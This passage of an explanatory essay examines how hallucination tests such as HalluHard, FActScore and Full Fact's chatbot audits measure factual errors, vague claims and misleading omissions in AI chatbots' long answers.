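Search helped most with research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with search than without. The other models, all tested without search, had average rates between 58.8% and 85.1%. Fan and colleagues published these results in February 2026, and today's leading models may do considerably better.

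The averages combine two measures. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that fail a check. In programming, it is the share of responses that contain at least one error, such as an instruction to install software that does not exist. Claude Opus 4.5's rates of 25.7% for programming and 84.0% for research are therefore not directly comparable, and its 60.0% average is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses.

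The rates also include some true statements, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a paper that does not exist. A model without search has to recall its references, which is much harder than recalling the facts themselves. This helps explain why the GPT-5 models had rates of about 1% on LongFact but 65% to 85% on HalluHard. The niche subjects must also account for some of the difference.

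For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the share of claims with a bad reference. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

| Model | All hallucinations | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
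| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search almost eliminated bad references for both models. But it barely reduced how often GPT-5.2 cited real papers for claims those papers did not support. A user who checked only that the papers existed would have missed most of the remaining errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that models often find a paper but cannot open its PDF, and that Claude did better because it cited encyclopedias more often.

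HalluHard has no equivalent of K. Its grader checks up to five randomly chosen claims from each response, which Fan and colleagues say reduces the advantage of writing fewer and less informative claims. Sampling gives long and short responses similar weight. But a random sample has, on average, the same share of false claims as the full response, so a model that makes only safe claims will still get a low hallucination rate.

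However, more detailed answers don't always contain a larger share of errors. On the legal questions, raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to high cut the hallucination rate from 46.4% to 25.7%, even though it increased the number of claims extracted by the grader from 1,267 to 1,477. Raising Claude Opus 4.5's effort from low to high also produced more claims, but the rate hardly changed.

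Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations. They tended to fall in programming, which Fan and colleagues attributed to narrower follow-up questions. A test with only one question per conversation would miss these effects.

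### Do short tests predict long answers?

Short tests such as SimpleQA are cheaper to run and easier to grade, so it would be convenient if they also predicted a model's reliability in long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking for the same facts in both forms.

The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, a language model wrote five short factual questions and one longer request that covered all five. The researchers checked the questions by hand. They gave the 3,000 short questions and the 600 long requests separately to 16 open models with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Another language model graded every answer against the designated answer.

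For nearly every model, the short and long answers got the same verdict on 73% to 78% of the facts, but two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ. For one question about dates, the right answer was "264 to 241 BCE". If a model gave "264 to 243 BCE" in the short answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the long one, that would count as agreement.

Agreement of about 75% is also less impressive when compared with chance. Most of the models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right. If a model were right 40% of the time in each format and the two results were unrelated, the verdicts would still match 52% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6).

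Obaid ul Islam and colleagues therefore also took the share of facts a model got right in both formats and subtracted the share it got wrong in both. The result was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. For a model with 75% agreement, −0.01 would mean that it got 37% of the facts right in both formats and 38% wrong in both, while −0.51 would mean 12% right and 63% wrong.

When the verdicts differed, the short answer was usually correct. Within the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. The fall alone does not prove this, because the language model that wrote the questions may have put better-known facts first.

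They also found that correct and incorrect facts came in runs. A fact was right about 30% of the time at baseline but 57% after four correct ones, and accuracy dropped from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. The researchers interpret this as momentum within a response. But half the articles were about popular subjects and half about obscure ones, so the model may produce a run of correct facts simply because it knows the subject well.

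For these small models, a short test somewhat overstates accuracy when one answer has to include several facts. The study did not test leading models, which may lose less accuracy. It also told the models to include only the information requested, so it did not measure errors in details they choose themselves. A model that writes a biography freely can leave out a date it does not know, which might make its long answers more accurate than its short ones.

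Models may also be less willing to abstain in long answers. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts and saw far more abstention than in HalluHard's long answers. The models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones, where they tended to guess. A model that declines a short question about an obscure paper may still supply the same detail in a long answer, so a low rate of wrong answers on a short test is weak evidence that its long answers are accurate.

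### Claims that are too vague to check

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor to FActScore, lists three assumptions behind this kind of scoring: whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims are equally important, and the information in the source does not conflict or overlap.

The first assumption fails for a claim such as "Sugeno was one of the most influential engineers of the period". A grader could find evidence of influence, but no source defines how much influence makes someone "one of the most influential", so two careful graders could disagree without either making a mistake.

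How a test treats uncheckable claims can change what it rewards. Suppose the model in the 20-claim example adds 20 vague compliments that nobody can check. It still makes two false claims, but they are now 5% of all claims instead of 10%. The false share of checkable claims stays at 11%, and the supported share of all claims falls from 80% to 40%. A developer could therefore halve the false share of all claims by adding empty praise, which is a good reason not to publish that figure alone.

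A vague claim can also be true and easy to support. If the model replaced its two false claims with "Sugeno received several awards" and "Sugeno published many papers", its share of supported claims would rise to 90% and its share of false claims would fall to zero. The reader would be less likely to be misled but would also learn less. Vagueness, like abstention in a short-answer test, avoids errors without giving the specific answer, but a grader can easily mistake it for knowledge.

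Treating all claims as equally important is convenient but wrong for many uses. In an answer about a medicine, a wrong dose and a wrong year of discovery each count as one false claim. A tester could give the dose more weight, but would then have to choose and defend a weight for every kind of claim. Reporting serious errors separately is simpler, because the tester only has to decide which errors are serious.

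Sources also conflict, as the two dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve showed. This is a bigger problem for long answers because the tester doesn't know in advance which claims the model will make. The tester therefore can't screen out disputed facts beforehand, and discovers a conflict only after looking for evidence. Marking such claims as uncheckable is fairer than scoring them against the first search result.

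### True claims that mislead by omission

A response can mislead without containing a false claim. NHS prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but many adults in England have to pay. Suppose someone in the UK asks, "Do I have to pay for prescriptions?" The table gives three possible responses.

| Response | Would a search support it? | Effect on a reader in Scotland |
|---|---|---|
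| "Adults under 60 usually pay a charge for each item." | Yes, on a page about England | Misleading |
| "Many adults in England pay, but prescriptions are free in the rest of the UK." | Yes | Helpful |
| "The rules depend on where you live." | Yes | True but not much use |

Claim-by-claim scoring could give all three 100%, because it checks only what a response contains. Recall at K does not solve this problem, because it counts the supported claims without checking whether the important one is among them.

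Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found real examples of this kind of omission. Its fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, October 2026). The 22 questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

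Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some gave outdated information as current or did not recognise that a policy or figure had changed. A few answers were inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Full Fact assesses factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance. Only factuality is close to what FActScore measures. Separate criteria let annotators record that an answer is out of date or poorly sourced without having to call it a hallucination. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to hold chatbots to the same editorial standards as public figures, whose statements can also be accurate word for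 word and still mislead.

Journalists have made similar judgements on a larger scale. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether answers provided context as a separate criterion, alongside accuracy, sourcing and the separation of opinion from fact.

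Scoring omissions requires deciding in advance what a good answer must include. Full Fact wrote benchmark answers for its questions. Fan and colleagues describe another test, KnowMT-Bench, that checks responses for a list of "must-have" facts. Such a checklist serves as the answer key, and for the prescription question it would require the response to mention the difference between the four nations.

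Making a checklist takes expert work, and the checklist covers only the questions its makers chose. They must also judge which facts are essential, which claim checking does not require, and people may disagree about that, especially in politics. But without a checklist, a score cannot show whether an answer is complete or selective. It is probably best to use software to check the claims in thousands of responses and have people examine a much smaller number with checklists.

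### Hidden intentions and answers that change

The person asking about prescriptions knows which country they live in, but the chatbot and the grader may not have that information. Deleting such questions from a short test is reasonable, but a long answer has room to cover each possibility, as the second response in the table does, or to state its assumption, for example by beginning "If you live in England".

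A tester can include these questions by writing down the imagined user's intention and keeping it from the model. The grader would then mark the first response as misleading if the user lives in Scotland, but as a good answer if the user lives in England. If the imagined users resemble real ones, the test would measure how often the model's assumptions mislead users. Conversations with follow-up questions, like HalluHard's, would also let the model ask what the user meant.

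Full Fact wants a chatbot to give materially the same answer over time, but also to keep up with the news. These aims conflict whenever a fact changes. If the government raised the prescription charge, a chatbot that kept giving the old figure would be consistent but wrong. A grader therefore has to know the right answer for each day before treating a change as a fault.

Even when a model clearly answers a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the difference may come only from random sampling. The search results may also have changed, or the company may have updated the model overnight. Asking the question 20 times on each day would help show whether the chance of a right answer had changed.

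Full Fact repeated its 22 questions daily, so it could detect inconsistent answers, which a test that asks each question once cannot. Repeating the questions does not make them a representative sample, however. If a chatbot gets one question wrong every day for ten weeks, that is strong evidence about how it handles that question but very little evidence about how it will handle the next one a user asks.
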